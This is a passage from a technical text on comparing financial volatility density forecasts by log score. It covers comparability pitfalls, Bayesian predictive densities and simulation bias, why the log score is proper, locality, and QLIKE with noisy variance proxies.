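The first part is the ordinary log score of the return. The second scores the model's density for the realized measure, x_t. A plain GARCH model gives no density for x_t, so only the return part, not the joint total, can be compared between the two models.

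The joint totals of two realized GARCH models may also not be comparable if the models use different realized measures. In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted one version to five-minute realized variance and another to a weighted average of 12 realized measures, with weights estimated along with the other parameters. On the S&P 500 estimation sample, the standard deviation of the measurement error was 0.537 in the first version and 0.451 in the second. With normal errors, that difference raises the realized-measure part of the total by ln(0.537/0.451), or 0.17 a day, which comes to nearly 800 over roughly 4,500 days. The return part improved by only 10.3 (20.6 in the paper's doubled form). Almost all of the apparent gain in the joint total would come from switching to a series that the model can track more closely.

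Even a change of units would raise the second part of the score without changing the return forecasts. If a modeller uses the logarithm of realized volatility instead of the logarithm of realized variance, every value and every error is half as large, so the second part rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, a day.

The order of the split also matters. Scoring x_t first and then the return given x_t is equally correct algebraically, but the density of the return given x_t is not a forecast, because nobody knows the day's realized measure at the previous close. Its score would usually look very good, since a day's realized variance reveals a lot about how far the price moved.

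Comparing only the return part of the log-likelihood puts the jointly estimated model at a slight disadvantage on the estimation sample, because its parameters must also fit the realized measure. *Realized GARCH, CBOE VIX, and the Volatility Risk Premium* (2021) gives an example with a third variable, the VIX, an index of expected volatility computed from S&P 500 option prices. The paper's competing models maximize the likelihood of returns and the VIX, while the realized GARCH model must also fit a realized measure. The realized GARCH model still had the higher likelihood for returns, for the VIX, and for the two together. The comparison is fair because all the models share these terms, and the disadvantage makes the result more convincing. Out of sample, the disadvantage may disappear, since fitting a second informative series can make the parameter estimates more stable.

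### The same days and the same return

Omitting a hard day from only one model's average gives that model an unfair advantage. Suppose the software fails to fit model A for day 4 and the researcher averages its other four scores. A's mean rises from −1.516 to −1.165, and its lead over B, still averaged over five days, grows from 0.030 to 0.381 a day. Scores can be missing because an optimizer fails, a realized measure is unavailable, or one model needs a longer window and so starts forecasting later. Failures are especially awkward because they may be most common in turbulent markets.

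The simplest remedy is to keep only the days for which every model has a forecast. That can remove the days on which the models differ most, so it may be better to reuse the previous day's parameters whenever a fit fails, provided the researcher fixes that rule before seeing the scores. In the neural study, Zhao and colleagues compare all six models on the same dates within each market. The dates differ between markets, so neither the sums nor the means can be used to judge which market's model is better.

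The models must also forecast the same variable. A return from the opening to the closing price leaves out the overnight move. If the trading session accounts for three quarters of the full day's variance, the open-to-close return has 13% lower volatility than the full-day return. An equally good normal forecast of it then scores about 0.14 higher per day, which adds up to 230 over 1,600 days.

Rescaled returns, the usual inputs of a neural network, cause the same problem. If a researcher divides S&P 500 returns by their standard deviation of 1.185% and scores the model on the result, each score is ln 1.185, or 0.17, too high. Subtracting that amount puts the scores back on the scale of percent returns. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by using rescaled returns only to train the network and computing every likelihood from returns in percent. They also subtract each window's mean, which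 is harmless because shifting a density doesn't change its height.

Forecasting the price instead of the return also changes the scale of the log score. Crisóstomo and Couso forecast the price of futures on the Spanish IBEX 35 index at each monthly expiry. The log score of a price density equals the log score of the corresponding density for the log return, in decimals, minus the logarithm of the price. That logarithm would be 7.5 for the lowest futures price in their data (1,882) and 9.7 for the highest (15,945.5). On any one date, the adjustment is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect rankings as long as the two kinds of density aren't mixed.

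With several assets, the forecast is a density for a vector of returns. Archakov, Hansen and Lunde (2020), in *A Multivariate Realized GARCH Model*, model nine assets jointly, and the score for all nine returns is not comparable with the score for one. A researcher can fairly compare the joint score with the sum of nine separate scores for the same assets and days. That sum is the joint log score of a forecast that treats the nine innovations as independent, so the difference includes any gain from forecasting correlations.

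## Scores for Bayesian and simulated forecasts

So far, each day's density has come from a single set of parameter estimates, treated as exact. A Bayesian forecaster instead averages the density over the parameter values that the data leave plausible. This average rarely has a formula, so the forecaster has to estimate it by simulation, which adds error to the log score.

### Averaging over parameters

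A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for the parameters θ and combines it with the likelihood of the returns in the window. The result is the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value of θ is given those returns. The predictive density is

p(r_{t+1} | data) = ∫ f(r_{t+1} | θ, data) p(θ | data) dθ,

the average of the forecast densities for every θ, weighted by the posterior. A plug-in density uses f at one value of θ, usually the maximum likelihood estimate.

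Averaging the forecast density over the posterior fattens its tails. Suppose innovations are normal with mean zero, and the posterior gives tomorrow's volatility an equal chance of being 0.9% or 1.1%. The averaged density then gives a fall of more than 4% a probability of 1 in 14,000, compared with 1 in 29,000 under a single normal density with the same variance. This is because, far from the mean, a higher volatility adds much more to the probability than an equally lower one takes away. If the return is exactly −4%, the log score is −8.27 for the averaged density and −8.84 for the single normal.

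Averaging over parameters fattens the tails of the predictive density less as the sample grows. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2026) uses the example of independent normal data with unknown mean and variance. With the standard prior for this model, the averaged density is a Student-t whose degrees of freedom rise by one with each observation, so it is almost normal after 250 days. When the window is long, averaging does not replace fat-tailed innovations, although a GARCH model has more parameters and leaves more uncertainty about tomorrow's volatility.

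With shorter windows, the difference can be visible in risk forecasts. Ardia, Kolly and Trottier (2017), in *The impact of parameter and model uncertainty on market risk predictions*, fitted eight GARCH-type models to eight stock indices on rolling 750-day windows. For each way of forming the density, they applied three tests to each model's 1% Value-at-Risk forecasts on each index, giving 192 tests. The tests rejected the forecasts 40 times with maximum likelihood estimates plugged in, 33 times with the posterior mean plugged in, and 25 times with the full Bayesian average. About half of the improvement came from the change of point estimate alone. The tests overlap heavily because they use the same forecasts, and at the 5% level the evidence was less clear.

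### The marginal likelihood as a sum of log scores

The Bayesian log score has a close link to the marginal likelihood, the standard Bayesian measure of a model's support. The marginal likelihood is the density that the model gave to the whole series before seeing any of it, averaged over the prior. By the chain rule of probability, its logarithm splits into one term per day:

ln p(r_1, …, r_T) = ln p(r_1) + ln p(r_2 | r_1) + … + ln p(r_T | r_1, …, r_{T−1}).

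Each term is the log score of a one-day forecast made with all the earlier returns.

The first few terms depend heavily on the prior because little data precedes them. Researchers therefore often drop the first t₀ terms and sum the rest. This sum is the predictive log-likelihood of an expanding-window forecaster. *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2007) compares models this way because ratios of predictive likelihoods keep the theoretical basis of Bayes factors (ratios of marginal likelihoods) without their sensitivity to the prior.

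### Six models of the S&P 500

Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, used predictive likelihoods to compare five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005. Ardia and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that allowing for parameter uncertainty improves the log scores of GARCH models. For the same index and years, Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, give the totals for six models. They used rolling windows of 1,250 days and scored 7,324 forecasts for each model:

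| Model | Parameters | Total log score | Mean per day | Behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, Student-t innovations | Averaged | −9,317.50 | −1.272 | |
| Hierarchical Markov normal mixture | Averaged | −9,336.60 | −1.275 | 19.1 |
| Stochastic volatility | Averaged | −9,460.93 | −1.292 | 143.4 |
| EGARCH, normal innovations | Plugged in | −9,549.41 | −1.304 | 231.9 |
| GARCH, normal innovations | Plugged in | −9,574.41 | −1.307 | 256.9 |
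| Normal, constant variance | Plugged in | −10,570.80 | −1.443 | 1,253.3 |

The mixture model is a hidden Markov model in which each state has its own mixture of normal distributions. In a stochastic volatility model, volatility has its own random shocks, so knowing all the parameters is not enough to calculate tomorrow's volatility exactly.

Allowing the variance to change raises the score by almost 1,000 points, the gap between the last two rows. The 257-point difference between the two GARCH models is harder to interpret, because the better one has both Student-t innovations and averaged parameters. With five-year windows, most of the gain probably comes from the innovations. Much of it may also come from very few days. On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 had a log return of −22.90%. If both models had forecast a volatility of 2% and the Student-t had eight degrees of freedom, that day alone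 would account for 52 of the 257 points.

Geweke and Amisano left out the early returns and used a rolling window, so the totals are not log marginal likelihoods. If they were, a lead of 19 would mean odds of about 200 million to one in favor of the leading model, assuming the two models started out equally likely. Geweke and Amisano still regard the gap as a strong sign of what a formal comparison would find. One reason for caution is that in their 2007 paper, the mixture model did better on S&P 500 returns than several ARCH models and a stochastic volatility model.

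Such odds also assume that one of the models is true. Averaging the densities of the EGARCH and mixture models, with weights of 0.47 and 0.53, gives a total of −9,280.34, which is 37 points better than the best single model. These weights come from the whole evaluation period, so a forecaster could not have used them at the time. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights every day from past scores only, the total was −9,282.68, only 2.34 points worse. A model can therefore score more than 200 points worse than another and still be useful in a combination, because it does better on some days.

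### The Monte Carlo estimate and its bias

To score a Bayesian forecast, a researcher usually draws M parameter values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method in which each draw starts from the one before. The researcher then computes the density of the observed return for each draw, averages the M densities, and takes the logarithm:

p̂ = (1/M) Σ f(r_{t+1} | θ^(m), data), log score ≈ ln p̂.

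The order of averaging and taking logs affects the score. In the example with two volatilities and a return of −4%, averaging the densities and then taking the log gives −8.27, while averaging the two log densities gives −9.16.

The average p̂ is right in expectation, but its logarithm is too low. To see why, write p̂ = p(1 + e), where p is the exact density and e is the relative error, with mean zero and variance Var(p̂)/p². For small errors,

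ln p̂ ≈ ln p + e − e²/2.

The term e averages zero and e² averages Var(p̂)/p², so the bias is about

−Var(p̂)/(2p²).

The variance of ln p̂ is about Var(p̂)/p², so the bias is half the variance of the estimated log score. If simulation gives each daily score a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is 0.005 a day, but it adds up to 8 points over 1,600 days. The random errors, if independent, give the total a standard deviation of only 4. Quadrupling the number of draws divides the bias by four and halves the random error.

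Outliers make the bias much worse because a few draws then account for most of the average. In the example, the draw with the higher volatility contributes 96% of the average density for a return of −4%, compared with 45% for a return of zero. The estimate will therefore be much too low if the draws happen to include too few high volatilities. Gustafsson and Villani derive the size of the effect for normal data with known variance. In one of their settings, with 50 draws and considerable uncertainty about the mean, their formula gives a bias of −0.0002 for an observation at the centre of the forecast and −0.024 for one three standard deviations away. The variance of the density across draws, as a share of p², grows exponentially with the squared distance from the centre.

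With normal innovations, the estimate is an average of M normal densities, whose logs all fall with the square of the distance from their means. The exact predictive density may have a much fatter tail, and no finite set of draws contains the extreme parameter values that produce it. The bias therefore lowers the score of a model with thin-tailed innovations more than that of a model with Student-t innovations, which exaggerates the fat-tailed model's lead. The plug-in scores need no simulation, so the bias could only have reduced the lead of the three averaged models that came first in the S&P 500 table.

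### How large the errors are

Gustafsson and Villani tested the usual estimate on a vector autoregression with normal errors, a model that forecasts several series from their joint past. They used quarterly US data on growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and scored 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019 with 5,000 draws per quarter. They then used the total scores to choose how strongly the prior should shrink the coefficients. In five repetitions with different random numbers, the best setting was 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. The data and model stayed the same, so the changes in ranking came entirely from simulation error.

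Much of this error came from the third quarter of 1980, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker was fighting inflation and the interest rate was unexpectedly low, far outside the forecast distribution. Even with 20,000 draws, the estimated score for that quarter varied by up to four or five points between runs, enough to count as strong evidence for the wrong setting.

Their alternative follows from the chain rule. The sum of the log scores after day t₀ is

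ln p(r_1, …, r_T) − ln p(r_1, …, r_{t₀}),

so two marginal likelihoods are enough. With this difference, four of the five repetitions chose 0.55 and the fifth chose 0.50.

The difference is more stable because of how the marginal likelihoods are computed. The method of the econometrician Siddhartha Chib uses Bayes' theorem at one fixed parameter value θ*, in a region where the posterior is high. For a single forecast, the theorem gives

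p(r_{t+1} | data) = f(r_{t+1} | θ*, data) × p(θ* | data) / p(θ* | data, r_{t+1}).

The first factor, which contains the outlier's tiny density, has an exact formula. Only the two posterior densities at θ* require simulation, and these are easier to estimate because many draws lie nearby. Bridge sampling, which compares the posterior with a known distribution fitted to the draws, gives similar stability for models where Chib's method doesn't apply.

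When Gustafsson and Villani gave the errors a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the outlier caused much less trouble. Over 50 runs with 2,000 draws each, the results were:

| Estimate | Mean total | Standard deviation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged densities | −921.34 | 0.54 | 27.0 |
| Difference, Chib's method | −921.22 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| Difference, bridge sampling | −921.20 | 0.09 | 470.5 |

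The usual estimate was lower by 0.12 to 0.14. This is close to the 0.15 given by the simple formula for the bias, which is half the estimate's variance (0.54²/2).

Their other experiment compared two priors in a regression on 35 Scottish hill races, for which the exact scores are known. They predicted each race from the other 34. When they used the usual estimate for races that a diagnostic had flagged as difficult, the random seed could change which prior scored better. The two priors' scores were clearly separated when they used the difference of marginal likelihoods instead.

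None of these experiments used daily returns. A GARCH model with a few parameters, fitted to more than a thousand observations, has less parameter uncertainty than a vector autoregression fitted to a few dozen quarters, so its errors should usually be smaller. But financial returns contain far larger outliers, and in a stochastic volatility model, uncertainty about current volatility remains even in long samples.

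### Why two marginal likelihoods are not enough for a rolling window

The difference gives the whole sum only when each forecast uses all past data. Let L(a, b) be the log marginal likelihood of the returns from day a to day b, and suppose that forecasting starts on day 1,001. With an expanding window, the first two scores are

L(1, 1001) − L(1, 1000) and L(1, 1002) − L(1, 1001).

When they are added, L(1, 1001) cancels, and the same happens on every later day. With a rolling window of 1,000 days, the second score is instead

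L(2, 1002) − L(2, 1001).

With a rolling window, L(1, 1001) includes the oldest return and L(2, 1001) does not, so the two do not cancel. Each day's forecast therefore requires its own pair of marginal likelihoods, which makes 3,200 for 1,600 forecasts.

The pairs also lose much of their advantage in precision. Each difference contains two simulation errors, and Gustafsson and Villani found that, in the model with Student-t errors, the difference was noisier than the usual estimate for individual quarters. A sensible compromise is to average densities on ordinary days and compute the pair only when a few draws dominate the average. Another is to let the window grow for 21 days and then drop the oldest 21 days at once. The intermediate terms would cancel within each block, so 1,600 forecasts would need 154 marginal likelihoods.

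### Stochastic volatility and simulated returns

Hosszejni and Kastner (2019), in *Modeling Univariate and Multivariate Stochastic Volatility in R with stochvol and factorstochvol*, describe software for Bayesian stochastic volatility models. In the basic version, with a mean return of zero, the log variance h follows

h_{t+1} = h̄ + φ(h_t − h̄) + s η_{t+1},

where h̄ is its long-run level, φ its persistence, s the size of its shocks, and η a standard normal draw. Volatility is exp(h/2).

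For each window, the stochvol sampler draws h̄, φ and s and the full path of past log variances. To score the next day, the forecaster simulates h_{t+1} from each draw's last log variance and a random shock, then computes the density of the observed return at that volatility. The score is the log of the average density across draws. The package's svsample_roll function automates this loop. It lets the user choose a moving or an expanding window and how often to refit, and it can return each day's predictive likelihood. In versions with a leverage effect, the shock to tomorrow's log variance is correlated with today's innovation, so the simulation must account for today's return.

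This estimate is less accurate for large returns, even if the parameters are known exactly. Suppose that tomorrow's log variance has a mean of zero (a volatility of 1%) and that s is 0.2. If the return is −5%, the largest contributions to the average come from log variances about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one draw in twenty is that high. The forecaster can reduce the error by integrating over the shock numerically for each parameter draw. Gustafsson and Villani substantially improved the estimate in their normal example by integrating out the variance with a formula.

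Some models produce only simulated returns, with no density for any single draw. The usual remedy is kernel smoothing, which replaces each simulated return with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves. This works well in the centre of the distribution, where the curves overlap, but badly in the tails. For example, with 10,000 simulated returns from a normal distribution with a volatility of 1%, a common rule of thumb sets the width of each curve at 0.168%, and the lowest simulated return is typically near −3.85%. If the actual return is −5%, the nearest curve is almost seven widths away and the smoothed density scores about −32, while the exact score is −13.4. If the lowest simulated return happened to be −4.3% instead, the score would be about −17, so one random draw can change the total by 15 points.

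Adding more draws helps only slowly, since even a million would typically reach only about −4.9%. Wider curves fill the gap but also increase the forecast's volatility. A forecaster can instead fit a parametric tail, such as a Student-t tail, to the simulated returns, and that tail then becomes part of the forecast.

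## Why the log score favours the true distribution

A forecaster who knows the true distribution of tomorrow's return cannot raise the expected log score by reporting a different distribution. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

Some reasonable-looking scores do not favour the true distribution. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of scoring a forecast by its density at the outcome, without the logarithm. Suppose that the true distribution of daily returns is normal with mean zero and a volatility of 1%. A forecaster who states this distribution scores 0.282 a day on average. A forecaster who says that the return will lie between −0.5% and 0.5%, with every value equally likely, scores 1 on the 38% of days when the return is in that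 range and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.383. Such a score rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. Under the log score, the narrow forecast would score minus infinity on the first day with a return outside the range.

### The proof and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Let p be the true density of the return and f any forecast density. The difference between their expected log scores is

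E[ln f(r)] − E[ln p(r)] = E[ln (f(r)/p(r))],

where the expectation is over returns drawn from p. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average, because the log curve bends downwards. (Hence the lower figure from averaging log densities in the earlier example with two volatilities.) Therefore

E[ln (f(r)/p(r))] ≤ ln E[f(r)/p(r)] = ln ∫ (f(r)/p(r)) p(r) dr = ln ∫ f(r) dr ≤ ln 1 = 0.

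The p inside the integral cancels, leaving the area under f, which is at most one. The two sides are equal only if f/p is constant. Both densities integrate to one, so the constant must be one and f must equal p.

The expected shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖f) = E[ln p(r) − ln f(r)] = ∫ p(r) ln (p(r)/f(r)) dr.

For example, if innovations follow a Student-t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, a normal forecast with the correct mean and variance loses 0.0153 a day in expected log score. This is close to the gain Zhao and colleagues got from Student-t innovations on the FTSE. The divergence depends on which density is the true one, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the innovations were normal and the forecaster assumed this Student-t, the loss would be only about 0.009.

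The true forecast has the highest expected log score, but it can score lower than a rival on most days. Suppose the true volatility is 1%, a rival forecast is 0.9%, and innovations are normal. The rival scores higher whenever the return is within 0.95% of zero, which happens on 66% of days. The true forecast still scores 0.012 higher per day on average, because its score falls much less on large moves. Over 250 days, though, its total score would be lower than the rival's about one time in eight.

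### Ranking models that are all wrong

Nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate a model's divergence from it. A comparison of two models doesn't require it, since E[ln p(r)] appears in both divergences and cancels:

KL(p‖f_B) − KL(p‖f_A) = E[ln f_A(r)] − E[ln f_B(r)].

The average score difference over the evaluation days estimates the right-hand side. The true density changes from day to day, but on each day it is the same for both models.

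Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, used this result to compare 80 models, made from ten innovation distributions and eight variance equations. They forecast 1,700 daily returns on the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ up to June 2003, with a rolling window of 1,703 days. Testing each model separately, they rejected all 80 as the true distribution on both indices at the 5% level.

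The scores could still rank the models. On the S&P 500, GARCH with normal innovations had a mean log score of −1.6437 (with the paper's sign reversed). The best model scored −1.6030, which is 69 points better over the whole period. It combined a mixture of two normal distributions with a variance equation that reacts differently to rises and falls. The gap is evidence that this model is closer to the true distribution than GARCH with normal innovations, but it doesn't show how far the model still is from that distribution.

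The true distribution also depends on what the forecaster knows. A GARCH model could give exactly the right distribution conditional on past daily returns and still score lower than a realized GARCH model, which also uses intraday prices.

### Estimation error and short windows

Let θ* be the parameter values that bring a model closest to the true density, and θ̂ the values estimated from the window. Bao and colleagues split the divergence into two parts:

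KL(p‖f_θ̂) = KL(p‖f_θ*) + E[ln f_θ*(r) − ln f_θ̂(r)].

KL(p‖f_θ*) measures misspecification, the error that remains even at the best parameters, θ*. The rest of the gap in expected log score between the true distribution and the fitted model comes from estimation error. This part can't be negative, because no parameter values have a higher expected score than θ*.

The expected log score is flat at its maximum, so the score lost to estimation error grows with the square of that error. In a correctly specified model with k parameters and a window of R days, this loss averages about k/(2R) a day when R is large.

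A richer model that contains the simpler one can't be further from the truth at its best parameters, but it has more parameters to estimate. Suppose that three extra parameters would bring a model closer to the truth by 0.002 a day if their best values were known:

| Window (days) | Added estimation error per day | Net gain per day | Net gain over 1,600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0060 | −0.0040 | −6.4 |
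| 750 | 0.0020 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | +0.0005 | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.0006 | +0.0014 | +2.2 |

With a 250-day window, the richer model scores lower, even though it is closer to the true distribution at its best parameters. Student-t innovations are a safer addition. Their one extra parameter lowers the score by about 0.002 a day with a 250-day window, and in the example above they raise it by 0.0153.

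The formula is only a rough guide, and estimation error of this size can't explain every failure of a flexible model. On the NASDAQ, Bao and colleagues tried GARCH with an inverse hyperbolic sine distribution, which has two parameters for skewness and fat tails. It scored −2.0531, compared with −2.0298 for GARCH with normal innovations. The difference of 0.0233 a day is about 40 times the loss the formula gives for two parameters and 1,703 days. A skewed Student-t, which is just as flexible, scored −2.0190. Perhaps the numerical search for the parameters failed in some windows.

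Adding evaluation days doesn't remove estimation error, because each forecast still uses parameters estimated from a window of R days. Whether this error should count against a model depends on the purpose of the comparison. Bao and colleagues treat it as negligible in large samples, which makes sense if the aim is to find the model that comes closest to the true distribution at its best parameters. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, keep it in the evaluation. Their approach is more useful to a forecaster who must use a 250-day window and would prefer the simpler model if it scores higher.

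### What a score difference means for a gambler

The log score also has an interpretation in money, which goes back to a 1956 paper on gambling by John Kelly. Suppose that a bookmaker divides the possible returns into narrow bands of width d and sets odds from some density g. A dollar on the band that contains the return then pays 1/(g(r)d). Forecaster A bets all of A's wealth, spread over the bands in proportion to f_A, so a fraction f_A(r)d of it is on the winning band. The wealth is multiplied by f_A(r)/g(r). If forecaster B does the same with f_B, A's wealth relative to B's changes by the factor

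f_A(r)/f_B(r) = exp(A's log score − B's log score).

The bookmaker's density cancels and the daily factors multiply, so the total score difference is the log of the factor by which A's wealth has grown relative to B's. With the best model's lead of 0.0407 a day on the S&P 500, a bettor using it would double their relative wealth every 17 trading days.

In betting terms, propriety means that a gambler who wants the fastest expected growth in log wealth should bet in proportion to the true probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the log score for this reason and measures a forecast's error as lost growth. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that an infinitely bad score can also make sense in these terms, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt.

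*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) has models bet against one another and treats each model's bankroll as its Bayesian credibility. If the bankrolls start equal, each model's later share of the money equals the probability Bayes' theorem would give it, assuming one of the models is true.

A lead in log score is not a trading profit, because no market offers fair odds on every narrow band of tomorrow's return and real trades have costs. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that someone who did face such bets could evaluate forecasts by the money they made. Du also interprets a score difference as a ratio of densities, as in the five-day example, where a mean lead of 0.69, or one bit, means twice the density.

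### Locality

The log score depends on the forecast density f only through its value at the observed return r, a property called locality. Two densities that agree at r get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. The quadratic score, 2f(r) − ∫ f(x)² dx, is strictly proper but not local, since the integral covers the whole density.

José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, every proper score of this local kind has the form

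a ln f(r) + b(r),

where a is a constant that is not negative and b(r) does not depend on the forecast. The log score is therefore essentially the only one.

A simplified argument shows why the score must be logarithmic. Suppose the returns are divided into bands with true probabilities p_i, and a forecaster who states probabilities q_i receives the score s(q_i) if the return falls in band i. The expected score is Σ p_i s(q_i), and the q_i must sum to one. If stating the true probabilities is best, moving a tiny amount of probability from one band to another must leave the expected score unchanged, so p_i s′(p_i) must be the same for every band. Since this must hold whatever the true probabilities are, p s′(p) must be a constant a, and so s(p) = a ln p plus a constant. With only two outcomes, one probability determines the other and the argument fails, which is why *Proper local scoring rules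 on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the result for more than two.

Other local scores exist if they may use derivatives of the density at the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the best known, the Hyvärinen score. With higher values better, it is

−(ln f)″(r) − ½[(ln f)′(r)]².

Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change these derivatives, so the score doesn't require the area under f. For the neural models of Zhao and colleagues, a researcher could compute the score without the numerical integral C.

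Bernardo argued for locality on the grounds that a score should depend only on the probability a forecaster gave to values very close to the outcome. Du shows that a score without this property can favour a forecast that gave the outcome a much lower density. Suppose forecast A is normal with mean −3% and volatility 0.5%, and forecast B is normal with mean 3% and volatility 1%. If the return is −4.2%, A gave it a density of 0.045 and B a density of about 2 × 10^−12. Yet B has the better quadratic score, −0.28 against −0.47, because the quadratic score subtracts the integral of the squared density, which is larger for the narrower forecast. The log score favours A, with −3.1 against −26.8 for B.

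Du also proves that any smooth one-to-one change of variable, like the earlier switches to decimals and to prices, leaves differences in log score unchanged. Such a change can reverse the ranking of forecasts under the quadratic score or CRPS.

The main objection is that a local score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have proposed distance-sensitive scores for this reason. The objection matters most when a density has several peaks. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's 1998 criticism that the log score has no lower bound and is sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Lowering a tail density from 10^−6 to 10^−8 hardly alters the distribution, but it reduces the score by 4.6 points if a return lands in that tail.

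Forecasters can also exploit locality when exact values repeat. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. A similar problem can arise with daily returns, because a share that closes at the same price on two consecutive days has a return of exactly zero. Suppose a forecaster takes a normal density with a volatility of 1% and moves 1% of the probability into a spike at zero with a standard deviation of 0.0001%. The score rises by 4.6 on each zero-return day and falls by only 0.01 on the others. The spike therefore raises the average score if more than about one return in 460 is exactly zero, and a narrower spike would raise it further.

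### When proper scores disagree

Any strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first in expectation. If all the forecasts are wrong, two proper scores can rank them differently, even with unlimited data.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare one forecast with double the true variance and another with half of it. With normal distributions and a true volatility of 1%, the expected shortfalls are:

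| Score | Variance doubled | Variance halved | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.097 | 0.153 | Doubled |
| CRPS | 0.020 | 0.014 | Halved |

This also happens with real forecasts. In a comparison of forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, Buchweitz and colleagues found that the team ranked sixth by the log score ranked second by CRPS.

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out when all proper scores give the same expected ranking of two forecasts. Both models must be correctly specified and free of estimation error, and one forecaster must know everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. Comparisons of volatility models almost always violate at least one of these conditions.

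In one simulation, Patton drew returns from a GARCH model with skewed, fat-tailed innovations. One forecast was a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the last 100 days, and the other was simply the distribution of those 100 returns. The normal forecast did better under a version of CRPS that weighted both tails equally, although its shape was wrong. When the weights emphasized the left tail, where the true distribution has more extreme returns, the other forecast did better. (The log score could not have compared them, because 100 separate points have no density.)

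Patton advises announcing the score in advance so that forecasters can take it into account when they estimate their models. Researchers who fit GARCH models by maximum likelihood and evaluate them by the log score already use the same criterion for both. A model fitted by minimizing CRPS may be at a disadvantage when evaluated by the log score.

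## Whether the score measures volatility or the shape of the distribution

The log score of a density forecast combines errors in the variance and errors in the shape of the distribution into one number. If every model uses normal innovations and the same mean, differences in score come only from the variance forecasts. If the models use different distributions, the one with the higher score may not forecast volatility better.

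### The cost of a wrong variance

Let s be the true variance of tomorrow's return and h the forecast, and suppose that the mean is zero and the forecast density is normal. The expected log score is −½ ln(2π) − ½ ln h − s/(2h). This is highest when h equals s, and any other forecast has an expected loss of

½[s/h − 1 − ln(s/h)].

If returns really are normal, this loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities. It depends only on the ratio of the true variance to the forecast, so an error by a given factor costs the same in calm and turbulent markets:

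| Forecast wrong by a factor of | Loss per day if too low | Loss per day if too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 3.349 | 0.701 |

Forecasting half the true variance lowers the score more than forecasting double, because of the z²/2 term. With half the variance, the average z² rises from 1 to 2, which lowers the score by 0.5, and the narrower density adds back only 0.347, for a net loss of 0.153. With double the variance, the wider density lowers the score by 0.347, but the average z² falls to 0.5, which adds back 0.25, for a net loss of 0.097. When the forecast is too high, the loss comes only from the wider density and grows with the logarithm of the forecast, whereas when it is too low, the loss grows in proportion to s/h, the ratio of the true variance to the forecast.

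For small errors the two sides are nearly equal, and the loss is about a quarter of the squared error in the log variance.

### QLIKE and noisy measures of volatility

The short form of the normal log score described earlier, with its sign reversed, is ln h + r²/h. This is QLIKE with the squared return as the stand-in for the true variance. Its general form is

QLIKE = ln h + v/h,

where v can be any estimate of the day's variance, which econometricians call a proxy. Lower values are better, and with squared returns, differences are again twice those in the log score.

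The normal score ranks variance forecasts correctly in expectation even if returns are not normal. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the squared deviation from the conditional mean averages the true variance s, so the expected QLIKE of a forecast h is ln h + s/h, which is lowest at h = s. This requires the right conditional mean. If the forecast mean is off by m, the squared deviation averages s + m², and the variance forecast with the best expected score is too high by m². For a daily stock index the effect is usually tiny. Ignoring the S&P 500's mean return of 0.034% would add less than 0.1% to the average variance.

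Many other losses don't have this property. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) shows that some losses favour the wrong forecast when the true variance is replaced with an estimate that is right on average but noisy. One such loss is the squared difference between the absolute return and the forecast volatility. With normal returns, the forecast that minimizes this loss implies a variance only 0.64 times the true variance, because the absolute return is on average smaller than the volatility. With Student-t returns and ν = 8, the ratio is 0.59. If the loss is instead the squared percentage error relative to the forecast, the forecast that minimizes it under normal returns is three times the true variance.

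Patton proved that, under regularity conditions, a loss ranks any two forecasts the same way with an unbiased proxy as with the true variance only if it has the form

A(h) + B(v) + C(h)(v − h),

where C is a decreasing function and A is its antiderivative. In such a loss, the proxy multiplies the forecast's part of the formula only in a straight line, so noise in v averages out. The ordinary squared error (v − h)² qualifies, and it is the only such loss that depends on v − h alone. QLIKE is the only one that depends on the ratio v/h alone.

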